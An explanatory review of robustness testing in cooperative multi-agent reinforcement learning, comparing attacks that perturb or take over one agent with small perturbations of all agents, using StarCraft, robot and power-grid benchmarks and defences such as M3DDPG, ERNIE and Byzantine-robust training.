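# Perturbing one agent or all agents: how the scope of an attack changes robustness tests in multi-agent reinforcement learning

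## What it means to perturb one agent or all of them

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and changes its behaviour to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several such programs, called agents, learn to act in one shared environment. In cooperative MARL, they all receive the same reward and so form a team. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) lists path planning for drone swarms, voltage control in power grids and traffic signal control among the proposed uses.

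A team that works well in simulation may still fail when a sensor drifts or an intruder takes over one of its members. Researchers therefore test trained teams by disturbing them and measuring how much reward they still earn. They can disturb only one member strongly or every member slightly, and the two tests can rank the same teams in opposite order.

### A team in StarCraft

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), by Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues, introduced a widely used testbed based on the video game StarCraft II. In its small battles, a separate agent controls each allied unit, and the game's built-in program controls the enemy. In one battle, three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, face five Zealots, which must come close to strike. The Stalkers do well by "kiting", or alternately backing away and firing so that the Zealots seldom reach them.

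Each agent controls one unit and sees only what lies within a circle around it. The default radius is 9 in the game's units of distance, while weapons reach 6, according to *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). For units inside the circle, the agent receives information such as distance, relative position, health, shield and type. The agents share a team reward. According to *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024), they earn points for damage to the enemy, 10 more for each kill and 200 for killing all enemy units, and the benchmark rescales the total so that the maximum is around 20.

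### The formal model

The usual mathematical model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives a full definition. With N for the number of agents, its parts are:

- the agents i = 1, …, N (the three Stalkers);
- a set S of states s (where every unit stands and how healthy it is);
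- for each agent a set A_i of actions (move, shoot at a given enemy);
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the state changes from s to s′ when the agents take the actions a;
- a reward function R(s, a), one number for the whole team;
- for each agent a set of possible observations o_i, and a function O that gives their probabilities;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, or else a fixed number of steps.

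The process is "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and actions. It is "partially observable" because no agent observes the state s directly, and "decentralised" because each agent acts on its own observations.

An agent's policy π_i is its rule of behaviour. It takes the history h_i of what the agent has seen and done, and returns a probability for each available action, π_i(a_i | h_i). The actions that all agents take at one step form the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_N). Since each agent consults only its own history, the probability of a joint action is a product:

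π(a | h) = π_1(a_1 | h_1) × … × π_N(a_N | h_N)

The value of the joint policy is the discounted reward that the team can expect over an episode, J(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t)].

The product lets us define the scope of an attack exactly. Perturbing one agent changes one factor and leaves the rest as they were, while perturbing all agents changes every factor. The reward depends on the joint action as a whole, so changing one factor can lose the team all of its reward or none of it, depending on what the other agents do.

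### Disturbing what an agent sees, or what it does

An observation perturbation leaves the policy alone and feeds it a false input:

ô_i = o_i + δ_i, with ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε

Here o_i is the true observation, δ_i is the change, and ‖δ_i‖ is the size of the change under a chosen norm. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the test allows per agent. The StarCraft benchmark divides each distance by 9 before the agent receives it. If ε = 0.1 and the bound applies to each feature separately, an adversary can shift an apparent distance by 0.9. A Zealot at distance 5.5, within the Stalker's reach, can then appear to be at 6.4, outside it. If the bound applied to the sum of the changes over all features, the same ε would allow far less total change.

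An action perturbation works at the other end of the policy:

π̂_i = ε·π_adv + (1−ε)·π_i

At each step, the adversary's policy π_adv picks the agent's action with probability ε, and the agent's own policy picks it otherwise. *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses this form with a separate ε for each agent. The adversary has full control of an agent when ε = 1 and none when ε = 0.

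The budget ε means different things in the two formulas. In the action formula, ε is a probability that directly limits the change in behaviour. Li and colleagues state that the absolute differences between the old and new action probabilities add up to at most 2ε. In the observation formula, ε is a distance that limits only the change in the input. If an agent shoots below an apparent distance of 6 and advances above it, a tiny δ_i near 6 changes the action completely, while a much larger one far from 6 changes nothing. The agent's margin for error is how far the input can move before the agent chooses wrongly, and two policies that earn equal reward without perturbation may have very different margins.

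A test can also perturb both observations and actions. In *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) use one attacker to falsify the observations from which the team chooses its actions, and a second that may replace those actions before they reach the environment. They prove that, for a fixed pair of attackers, any joint policy has the same value in this setup as in an ordinary Dec-POMDP with altered dynamics. The perturbed team can therefore be treated as the same team in a worse environment, with its robustness measured by the reward it earns there.

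### Random, greedy and learned attacks

A budget limits the disturbance, but a separate rule has to pick δ_i or π_adv, and researchers use rules of very different strength. In a second 2025 paper, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues applied three of these rules at both scopes and concluded that robustness at one scope does not carry over to the other.

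Random attacks are the weakest. They add Gaussian noise to an observation or replace actions with random ones, roughly as a poor sensor or a faulty motor would.

A greedy attack looks for the most harmful disturbance at the current step and does not plan ahead. For actions, the adversary takes the one with the lowest Q-value, which is the trained network's estimate of the reward to come after that action. Where no such network is available, Li and colleagues' empirical study substitutes the action that the policy considers least likely. For observations, the study uses an attack by the name of Maximal Action Difference, which searches within the budget for the false observation ô_i that makes

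D_KL(π_i(· | o_i) ‖ π_i(· | ô_i))

as large as possible. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions lie. The attack thus maximises the change in behaviour and takes that as a stand-in for harm, which it need not be.

Attacks are learned because a wrong action does not necessarily lose the battle. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can act wrongly at many steps without much effect on long-term reward. They add that the networks that estimate a team's total reward are trained on the assumption that every agent will choose well, so they predict badly once one of them misbehaves. An adversary that relies on those estimates inherits the error. Lin and colleagues instead train the adversary by reinforcement learning. They hold the teammates' policies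 fixed, making the teammates part of the victim's environment, and search for the victim behaviour that minimises the discounted team reward over the episode. If the adversary can change only the observations, a second step looks for a δ_i that makes the victim take the chosen action.

An adversary that perturbs several agents at once has to coordinate its disturbances, so it faces a multi-agent problem of its own. Its training may then stop short of the worst attack, which would make the team look more robust than it is. The scope of an attack is therefore harder to separate from the adversary's strength in practice than in theory.

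Attacks of the same type also vary in strength. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a software library and benchmark for adversarial reinforcement learning, cites earlier work in which attacks that refine a perturbation over several gradient steps are often stronger than attacks that take a single step. The adversary's knowledge also matters. Zhu and colleagues give their adversary access to the global state and the victims' algorithms, while Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study adversaries that have access only to the agents' observations, or to nothing, and still report effective attacks across 22 environments. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that perturbations in reinforcement learning compound along a trajectory, so an aggressive attack can make a task practically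 unsolvable. A test that uses such an attack can't rank policies, because they all get the same bad score.

### The four settings of a test

Whoever designs a robustness test has to fix the number of perturbed agents m, the budget ε per agent, the rule that selects the victims, and the strength of the adversary. The first two define the set of disturbances that the test covers. For observations it is

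D(m, ε) = { (δ_1, …, δ_N) : ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε for every i, and δ_i ≠ 0 for at most m agents }

and for actions the same definition holds with the mixing formula in place of δ_i. The single-agent test is the point (1, ε_one) in this family and the all-agent test the point (N, ε_all). Testers usually make ε_one the larger of the two. In the observation tests of Li and colleagues' empirical study, for instance, the budget is 0.2 for one agent or 0.1 for each of them.

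If the two tests had equal budgets, every disturbance of one agent would also be a permitted disturbance of the whole team, with the other δ's equal to zero. D(1, ε) therefore lies inside D(N, ε), and against a perfect adversary no team could score higher in the all-agent test than in the single-agent test. When the single-agent budget is larger, neither set contains the other. For two agents, if the size of the first disturbance is plotted against the size of the second, the all-agent test covers a square of side 0.1, and the single-agent test covers two line segments that run along the axes from 0 to 0.2. A team can therefore pass the all-agent test but fail when one agent is disturbed by 0.2. It can also pass the single-agent test but fail when both agents are disturbed by 0.1 at once.

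The choice of victims matters only when m < N. With ten agents, there is one way to perturb all of them, ten ways to perturb one, and 252 ways to perturb five. Lin and colleagues assume the adversary has chosen a single victim beforehand. Zhu and colleagues draw the victims at random, so that a lucky or deliberate choice does not make the attack look stronger. Li and colleagues' vulnerable-agent paper minimises the reward over all sets of k victims as well as over the adversary's policy, which makes choosing the victims a search problem of its own. These rules can give very different scores for the same m and ε. For example, a team that cannot succeed without one particular agent looks robust on average over random victims but not in the worst case.

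The summed budget, mε, is a rough way to compare the two scopes. By that measure, the all-agent test is often much larger. The power-grid tasks in the empirical study have teams of 6, 22 and 38 solar inverters. At 0.1 per agent, the summed budgets are 0.6, 2.2 and 3.8, compared with 0.2 for the single-agent test at every team size. In the vulnerable-agent paper's theory, the average budget, mε/N, approximately bounds how far an attack can shift the overall mix of actions in a very large team. By this measure, one fully controlled agent is equivalent to ten agents at ε = 0.1. That equivalence is reasonable when the reward depends only on the mix of actions, but not in a small team with distinct roles, because the harms from perturbing individual agents do not simply add up. Zhu and colleagues define this discrepancy for safety costs as the effect of changing several agents together minus the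 sum of the effects of changing each one alone.

### A constructed example

In an illustrative example with made-up numbers, four agents each make one decision. The team succeeds under policy R (for redundancy) if at least three agents act correctly, while policy M (for margin) requires all four to do so. Small noise makes each perturbed agent err with probability 0.2 under R and 0.01 under M. A strong perturbation makes the perturbed agent err every time. Unperturbed agents never err, and errors are independent.

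Perturb one agent strongly. R still has three correct agents and succeeds with probability 1; M has lost one of the four it needs and succeeds with probability 0. Now perturb all four slightly. R succeeds if no agent errs or exactly one does:

0.8⁴ + 4 × 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.4096 + 0.4096 ≈ 0.82

M succeeds only if no agent makes an error, which has probability 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. R ranks first by the largest possible margin in the single-agent test, but M ranks first in the all-agent test.

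In the single-agent test, the perturbation overwhelms the victim's margin for error, so the score depends only on whether the other three agents can manage without the victim. In the all-agent test, no untouched teammate is left to make up for a failure, so the score depends heavily on how rarely each agent fails. Redundancy still raises R's score from 0.41 to 0.82, but that is not enough to offset an error rate twenty times as high.

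The two tests differ in both m and ε, however, and the intermediate cases show how much each contributes.

| Perturbed agents (m) | R, small noise | M, small noise | R, strong perturbation | M, strong perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

With the noise held small, the order changes between one perturbed agent and two, so scope alone can reverse a ranking. But R's lead at m = 1 is then only 0.01, and its lead of 1 against 0 comes from the larger budget. If a strong single-agent test and a mild all-agent test give different rankings, an experimenter cannot tell how much of the disagreement is due to the number of agents perturbed. The right-hand columns also show why the summed budget is a poor measure of harm, since under R the team loses everything when two agents are perturbed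 together but nothing when either is perturbed alone.

The reversal depends on how often each policy's agents err. If the agents of both policies erred equally often, R would do at least as well as M in every test, because anything that satisfies M's condition also satisfies R's. M stays ahead in the all-agent test only while its agents err less than about 4.9 per cent of the time. Agents with one shared network and similar inputs might tend to err together rather than independently. If all four always did, M would still lead, scoring 0.99 to R's 0.80.

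Real tasks plausibly lean towards either M or R. In two of the robot-hand tasks in the empirical study, one hand passes or throws an object to the other, and the object falls if either hand fails, much as under M. In the power-grid tasks, the voltage at each point depends on the power at all the others, which gives neighbouring inverters some room to compensate for a faulty one, as under R. Zhu and colleagues call such compensation Cooperative Resistance and define it as a response by the unperturbed agents that lowers the safety cost, so it cannot occur when m = N, because every agent is perturbed.

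## One agent perturbed: the StarCraft attack and the takeover of a single team member

Attacking a single agent leaves its teammates the most room to compensate. Research on attacks against cooperative teams also began with this scope, in a 2020 study that Lin and colleagues believed was the first on the subject. They attacked only one agent because an intruder may gain access to one node of a distributed system without reaching the others. They also suspected that cooperation, while helping agents do better as a team, makes the team more vulnerable to the failure of any one member.

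### A false observation for one Stalker

The team played the StarCraft map 2s3z, with two Stalkers and three Zealots on each side. It had learned through QMIX, an algorithm in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and a "mixing network" combines the estimates into a value for the whole team. Without an attack, the team earned the full reward of 20 and won almost every battle (98.9 per cent in the paper's abstract, 99.8 per cent in its results table). The attack always targeted one of the Stalkers, and the other four agents kept their original policies.

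The first step of the attack is to choose a wrong action for the victim. To compare rules for making this choice, Lin and colleagues let the adversary control the Stalker directly and ran 500 games with each rule.

| How the adversary chooses the Stalker's action | Average team reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value according to the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.4% |
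| Lowest value according to the Stalker's own network | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| Learned by reinforcement learning | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned, with a penalty for actions that are hard to induce | 9.35 | 0% |

The penalty in the last row grows with the gap between the values the Stalker assigns to its preferred action and to the adversary's choice. The wider the gap, the harder it is to make the Stalker switch by falsifying its observation. The adversary therefore learns to choose actions with a wide gap only when they will harm the team a lot.

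The second step is to find a false observation that makes the Stalker take the chosen action. The Stalker's observation consists of 96 numbers between −1 and 1. A standard gradient attack, which shifts all of them slightly to disturb the network's output, was less effective than random control of the Stalker, and the team still won 28.7 per cent of its battles. This is partly because changing one feature tends to move the values of all actions together. For example, making the Stalker's health appear lower may reduce the value of every action without changing their ranking. Lin and colleagues therefore changed pairs of features that together raised the value of the chosen action and lowered the total value of the others. They repeated this until the Stalker switched actions, and started again with a larger step size if it did not.

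With this method the team's reward fell to 9.4 and it won no battles. The reward dropped by 10.62 points, compared with 10.65 under direct control, so falsifying the Stalker's observations did almost as much harm as controlling it.

The changes to an observation added up to 8.33 on average. This is a measured average, not a budget like ε, because the search could keep enlarging its steps up to a maximum. The total is hard to call small or large. It is less than the 9.6 that would result from moving each of the 96 features by 0.1, but it is enough to move four features from one end of their range to the other. The learned attack was the strongest only when the search could take larger steps. When the step size was held at 0.1, the team won 2 per cent of its battles against the greedy choice of action and more than 80 per cent against the learned choices, because the adversary often could not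 induce the actions it had learned to choose.

Most of the damage did not require a learned adversary. Under both lowest-value rules, the Stalker walks out of the enemy's sight and hides until its team has lost. The others fight four against five, and the team earns about 10.5 points. The Stalker's absence therefore accounts for roughly 9.5 of the 10.65 points lost, or 89 per cent. The learned adversary adds little, although Lin and colleagues sometimes saw the victim lure some of its teammates away.

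The 9.4 therefore mainly measures how much the team depends on one Stalker. It does not show whether the policy is at fault or whether four agents are simply too few for this map. A team of four trained for the same battle would be the relevant comparison. Some evidence suggests that the training algorithm matters too. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) ran a different test on the same map, using QMIX and MAPPO, an algorithm that improves each agent's policy using a shared value estimate. Both teams won every battle without an attack. When the test disturbed the state information, the QMIX team won 9 per cent of battles and the MAPPO team 66 per cent, although their agents' networks had the same structure.

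### Taking over a team member

In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) give the adversary full control of one agent (ε = 1 in the action formula), without using false observations. The adversary can take only the actions available to that agent and has no access to its teammates' networks or inputs. It can still harm the team because the teammates see what it does and respond. Only one factor of the joint policy changes, but every teammate's history h_j now includes the adversary's behaviour.

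To encourage this kind of harm, Li, Guo and colleagues pay the adversary for influence on top of its ordinary reward r_adv, which rises as the team does worse:

r = r_adv + λ · Σ_j I_j

where I_j is the influence on teammate j and λ sets its weight. An obvious candidate for I_j is the mutual information between the adversary's action a and the teammate's next action b_j, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

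I(a; b_j) = H(b_j) − H(b_j | a)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and both terms also depend on the current state and the teammates' current actions. An adversary can raise the mutual information without influencing anyone. Suppose a teammate goes left with probability 0.2 and right with probability 0.8, whatever the adversary does. If the adversary learns to copy it, the mutual information rises from 0 to 0.72 bits, although the teammate behaves as before. Li, Guo and colleagues drop the term H(b_j | a) because it lets the adversary gain by conforming to the others.

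What remains rewards the adversary for making the teammate unpredictable, and an unpredictable teammate is not necessarily a harmful one. They replace that aim with a specific target action for each teammate. When the actions are discrete, the measure becomes

I_j = −‖ E_a[p(b_j | a)] − target_j ‖₁

The term p is a separate network's prediction of the teammate's next action, and E_a averages over the actions the adversary might take. The term target_j puts all the probability on one action. A second learned policy, which sees the whole state during training, picks that action to do the team the most harm over the episode. If the teammate's predicted probability of taking the target action is 0.7, I_j is −0.6, and if it is 0.2, I_j is −1.6.

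I_j measures how close a teammate comes to the harmful action, so a teammate that would have made the mistake anyway scores just as high as one the adversary pushed into it. The measure can still be useful for training an adversary, but an evaluator can't use it to tell how much harm the adversary caused.

The experiments covered six StarCraft tasks, six tasks with simulated robots whose joints belong to different agents, and a swarm of ten small wheeled robots. All the teams were trained with MAPPO, and the adversary always took over the first agent. This attack did more harm than the competing attacks in 10 of the 12 simulated tasks. The paper's first version gives figures for two of them. In a StarCraft battle, the team's losses minus the enemy's rose from −4.4 to 9.0. This score was used because a win rate cannot distinguish between two attacks that both reduce it to zero. In HalfCheetah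 6x1, where six agents each move one joint of a running robot, the reward for forward speed fell from 2310 to 73.

### How much of the harm passes through the teammates

In a StarCraft battle of ten marines against eleven, Li, Guo and colleagues saw the team split into two groups that reached the enemy at different times. The marines also spread their fire over many targets instead of killing enemies one at a time. These look like the effects of a misleading teammate, but Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that Li, Guo and colleagues do not show whether teams fail because of the adversary's influence or because they have lost an ally. In Peng, Zheng and colleagues' own experiments, one agent acting at random severely raised the failure rate, much as Lin and colleagues had found on 2s3z.

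The objection is a good one, but the first version of the minority-influence paper partly answers it. The paper notes that nine marines never beat eleven. It therefore uses a StarCraft team with one extra agent, which is trained with the others and then taken over, leaving as many loyal agents as the original map provides. But the loyal agents have still learned to fight with one more companion than they now have. Separating the effect of losing that companion from the effect of its influence would need a further run in which the added agent stands idle.

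The objection is harder to answer for HalfCheetah, because all the agents share one body. A hijacked joint can disrupt the robot's stride mechanically even if the other five joints do not react to it.

The wheeled robots provide the clearest evidence of influence. Their task is to gather in one place, and the adversary's reward is larger the farther apart they are. In ten runs per method, the adversary trained for influence scored 53.24 on average and the best competing attack scored 47.81, a statistically significant difference. Under the competing attacks, the adversary drove away and the other nine robots gathered as usual. Only the adversary trained for influence got another robot to follow it. The competing attacks therefore approximate the effect of losing one robot, and the extra 5.43 points, a modest increase of about 11 per cent, approximate the added effect of misleading another.

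Peng and colleagues avoid the confusion by leaving the team complete. They train bystanders that belong to neither side to disturb the team through the shared environment. On a map with eight marines, they report an 87 per cent reduction in the win rate.

Teams can partly learn to compensate for a compromised member. *Model and Method*, a paper on attacks during training, argues that attacks on finished policies may exaggerate the harm because the learners never anticipated an attacker. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023) supports this. Its adversary can take over any agent and use whatever harmful policy it learns. In one ordinarily trained team, two members followed the adversary out of the battle and left the last member to face three opponents. In a team trained for such takeovers, two weakened agents retreated while a healthy one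 moved forward to shield them.

Retraining a team against an adversary may protect it only against that adversary. Li, Guo and colleagues retrained the HalfCheetah team with their adversary sometimes controlling the first agent, and the team's forward reward under that attack rose from 73 to 1457. When they trained a new adversary against the improved team, the reward dropped to 18.

Zhu and colleagues have since made compensation part of the attack. Their adversary predicts how the untouched agents will respond and accounts for that response when choosing a perturbation. In a driving task with six agents and one victim, the other agents changed their actions more from step to step as safety costs rose, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as a sign of stronger compensation. The predictions also improved most there. Zhu and colleagues used a single victim to exclude interactions among several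 compromised agents.

### Errors that do no harm alone

A single-agent test misses those interactions. A team like policy R in the constructed example succeeds when any one agent is strongly perturbed but fails when any two are, so even its lowest single-agent score does not reveal the weakness.

Taking over one agent can expose some joint errors, since that agent may mislead several teammates at once, as when the marines scattered their fire. But it can expose only the combinations of errors that one agent can provoke through its visible behaviour. A fault that shifts every agent's distance readings simultaneously may produce quite different combinations.

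### One victim, the average victim or the worst

Even with m fixed at 1, a team of N agents has N possible scores. Let J_i be the reward the team earns when agent i is the victim. A tester can report J_k for one victim k chosen beforehand, the mean (J_1 + … + J_N)/N, or the minimum over all i.

Suppose two hypothetical teams each have two Stalkers and three Zealots. Team A earns 9 if the victim is a Stalker and 18 if it is a Zealot. Team B earns 14 whichever agent is the victim.

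| Reported score | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed victim, a Stalker | 9 | 14 |
| Fixed victim, a Zealot | 18 | 14 |
| Mean over all five victims | 14.4 | 14 |
| Worst victim | 9 | 14 |

The ranking of the teams changes twice, even though the adversary and budget stay the same. The mean suits random breakdowns, with more weight on agents that break down more often. The minimum is the right figure for an intruder who can choose which agent to attack. Testing a fixed victim is informative when there is reason to expect trouble at that agent, for example because it alone has an exposed sensor.

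A worst-victim score is the lowest of several noisy averages, so it tends to lie below the true minimum. If all agents matter equally, the score is too low by about 1.2 standard errors in a team of five and 1.5 in a team of ten, which makes larger teams look more fragile even when they aren't. Scoring the chosen victim again on fresh episodes removes this error. A learned attack can instead make the score too high, because it needs a separate adversary for each victim and the one for the most important agent may train badly. Training all these adversaries also takes a lot of computation, which is one reason for algorithms that search for harmful victims.

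By this classification, both early papers report fixed-victim scores. Lin and colleagues' 9.4 comes from attacking one Stalker, so we can't tell from it what would have happened with a Zealot. Li, Guo and colleagues took over the first agent in their main experiments. In the first version of their paper, they also tried all nine positions in one StarCraft battle, and their attack did more harm than its competitors in eight. That result is evidence that their attack is stronger than the others, but it is not a mean or worst-case score for the team. Position also mattered for defence. In the same battle, training with an adversary in the first position lowered the adversary's score by 3.2 points when it was in that position and by 2.1 points when it was elsewhere.

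Later researchers have relaxed the fixed choice of victim. The adversary may now take over any agent, as in the 2023 Byzantine paper, or pick its victims by a measure of their importance, as in one of the attacks of Andam and colleagues. Some attacks move during the episode to the teammates that respond. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the old set-up, perturbing one Stalker in a QMIX team on 2s3z. It reports a larger loss of reward than FGSMLW, which, judging by its name, is a gradient attack aimed at the victim's lowest-value action. In Lin and colleagues' tests, even a repeated version of such an attack took only 8.36 points from the team, compared with 10.62 for their best method, so the newer result does not establish a new worst case even for that one Stalker.

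## Training against small perturbations of every agent, and what happens when one agent fails completely

Training agents with disturbed teammates might keep a team from collapsing when one member fails. One early method disturbs all the other agents slightly instead of one agent strongly. Li and colleagues' 2025 empirical study cites it as a defence that breaks down when a single agent is attacked, and uses this to argue that robustness to one kind of attack correlates weakly with robustness to the other. Whether the method fails in that way, and why, is harder to establish than the citation suggests.

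### Training against the worst response of all the others

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, known as M3DDPG. Agents that train together can learn behavior that works only with their training partners, and they may do badly when an opponent changes its strategy. M3DDPG is meant to prevent this by training each agent against the worst actions the others could take.

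It extends MADDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions. Zhou, Liu and Tang (2023) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that each MADDPG agent takes the others' actions into account during training but uses only its own information afterwards. Agent i has a policy μ_i, which turns its observation into an action, and a critic Q_i, a network that estimates future reward using the actions of all N agents. Because the critic takes the others' actions as inputs, the training algorithm can calculate how the estimate would change if they acted differently.

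With θ_i for the parameters of agent i's policy, M3DDPG maximises

J_M(θ_i) = min over all a_j^t with j ≠ i of E[Σ_t γ^t r_i(s_t, a_1^t, …, a_N^t)], where a_i^t = μ_i(o_i^t)

The agent looks for the policy that earns the most when all the others take the actions that are worst for it at every step. The critic's estimate follows the same assumption:

Q_i(s, a_1, …, a_N) = r_i + γ · E[min over all a′_j with j ≠ i of Q_i(s′, a′_1, …, a′_N)]

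Here s′ is the next state and a′_i is the action agent i's policy takes there. Each agent solves its own version of this problem, with the other agents as the adversary, so it trains against perturbations of the other N − 1 agents' actions but never of its own.

Finding the exact minimum at every update would take too much computation. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore take a single step. They treat the critic as linear around the others' current actions and shift each action in the direction that lowers the estimate fastest:

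ε̂_j = −α_j · g_j / ‖g_j‖, where g_j is the gradient of Q_i with respect to a_j

The step needs only one additional gradient computation. Its length α_j sets how far agent j's action moves, much like a perturbation budget. At α = 0 the method reduces to MADDPG. A longer step covers more of what the others might do, but the linear approximation becomes less accurate and the agents may fail to learn good policies. Li, Wu and colleagues chose α from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In games with both allies and opponents, they found that perturbing the allies as well, by less than the opponents, improved the policies further, although they had expected to need perturbations only for the opponents.

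The approximation narrows what M3DDPG protects against. The exact minimum includes the case in which one teammate does its worst while the rest behave normally, so an agent would earn at least J_M in that case. This guarantee may be worth little in a cooperative task, where an agent whose teammates are all hostile can achieve very little. The single step covers only actions close to the normal ones, so it gives no guarantee when a teammate fails completely.

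Suppose an agent can rely on two teammates or work alone. Working alone always earns 5. Relying on the teammates earns 5(x_1 + x_2), where x_j runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well teammate j does its part. Normally both values are 0.9, so relying on the teammates earns 9. Training with α = 0.1 lowers both values to 0.8. Relying on the teammates still earns 8, so the agent learns to rely on them. If one teammate then fails completely (x_1 = −1) while the other stays at 0.9, the agent earns −0.5.

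The agent would have learned to work alone if α had been greater than 0.4, or greater than 0.8 if training had perturbed only one teammate. Perturbing more agents therefore helps in this example, and the agent is unprepared because α was too small. A larger α also has a drawback, since an agent that works alone scores 4 points less whenever both teammates function normally.

### What the original experiments tested

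Li, Wu and colleagues compared M3DDPG with MADDPG in four simple simulated games, each with two or three cooperating agents and one adversary. In keep-away, two agents try to reach a landmark and push the adversary away from it. In predator-prey, three predators chase a faster prey. The other two games involve sending a message past an eavesdropper and hiding which of two landmarks is the real target.

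The researchers evaluated every pairing of the two methods on the same 2,500 starting configurations. In all four games, the cooperating agents scored highest when they trained with M3DDPG and their adversary with MADDPG, and lowest the other way round. In a harder test, the researchers froze the cooperating agents and trained a new adversary from scratch solely to lower their reward. The M3DDPG agents again earned more reward than the MADDPG agents in all four games.

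None of the 2019 experiments tested what happens when a teammate turns hostile. Such a teammate stops contributing to the team and can also mislead the others. The second test includes one agent that is free to act as harmfully as it can, and *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* describes it that way. But that agent was an opponent from the start, so the team never depended on its help and had no reason to follow its lead.

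Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledged that a single gradient step explores only locally worst situations, so agents may behave badly when opponents use drastically different strategies. *ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) replaces the same intractable minimisation with a convex relaxation of the neural network, an easier problem whose solution bounds the original. This can improve the search for the worst case, but the result still depends on how large a change in the other agents' behaviour the search allows.

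### Small disturbances of every agent's input

M3DDPG perturbs actions. Two later methods deal with small errors in what the agents observe. ERNIE, by Bukharin and colleagues (2023), penalises policies that change sharply with their input. A penalty of this type can take the form

λ · max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of D(π_i(· | o_i), π_i(· | o_i + δ_i))

where D measures the distance between two distributions over actions and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this is the quantity that the Maximal Action Difference attack maximises, so the agent effectively trains against that greedy attack. With such a penalty on every agent, each member of the team should make fewer errors when all of them receive slightly wrong inputs. In the earlier constructed example, this would increase the margin for error on which policy M depends.

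The benefit is less certain when one agent fails completely. A smooth policy can't help an agent once an attacker has replaced that policy. The other agents may see their teammate somewhere unexpected, or not at all, and this change in their observations can be much larger than ε. They may also need to change their plans abruptly at the first small sign of the failure, which the penalty discourages.

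In their empirical study, Li and colleagues trained ERNIE on top of MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO designed for teams of different kinds of agents. They compared default training settings, such as learning rates, with settings they had selected by running the same algorithms without ERNIE. The selected settings raised ERNIE's average robustness by 65.83 per cent and its reward without perturbation by 89.43 per cent. Both sets of runs used ERNIE, so these gains come from the settings and not from ERNIE's penalty. The averages do not separate perturbations of one agent from perturbations of all agents, but they show that training settings alone can make the same defence look much stronger or weaker. This complicates comparisons of defences built on different algorithms.

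He et al. (2023) modelled observation errors as a game. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (2023) summarises their model, in which each of the N agents has its own adversary. The adversary replaces the agent's information about the state with false information. The true state stays the same, so the adversary can do harm only by making the agent choose badly.

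A solution to this game is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own policy. He et al. proved that one exists under certain conditions by showing that the game is equivalent to a two-player zero-sum game in which each player has finitely many strategies and remembers everything it has observed and done.

The conditions matter because a solution does not always exist. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (Han, Su and colleagues, 2022) shows that a closely related game, in which the perturbations have a limited size, need not have an optimal policy or a robust Nash equilibrium. One difficulty is that an adversary may be able to make two situations look alike. The agent must then act the same way in both, even if the best action in one is the worst in the other. Han, Su and colleagues instead look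 for the policy with the highest expected value under the worst perturbation.

### Inferring which teammate is hostile

In these games every agent faces a perturbation, whereas the 2023 Byzantine paper assumes that at most one agent is fully compromised in each episode. Its method, EIR-MAPPO, gives each agent i a type θ_i, which is 0 if the agent is loyal and 1 if it is an adversary. The types are fixed at the start of an episode, and agents are not told each other's types. When θ_i = 1, the adversary's policy π̂_i replaces the agent's own. This is the action perturbation described earlier, with ε = 1.

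A team can prepare for this uncertainty in two ways. Under an *ex ante* equilibrium, it maximises its average reward over the probabilities that held before the episode began:

max over π of E_{p(θ)}[min over π̂ of V_θ(s)]

V_θ(s) is the value of state s when the types are θ. In an *ex interim* equilibrium, the agents replace the initial probabilities p(θ) with p(θ | H), which they update from the history H of their observations and actions. They can therefore cooperate fully with teammates that appear loyal and protect themselves from one that does not.

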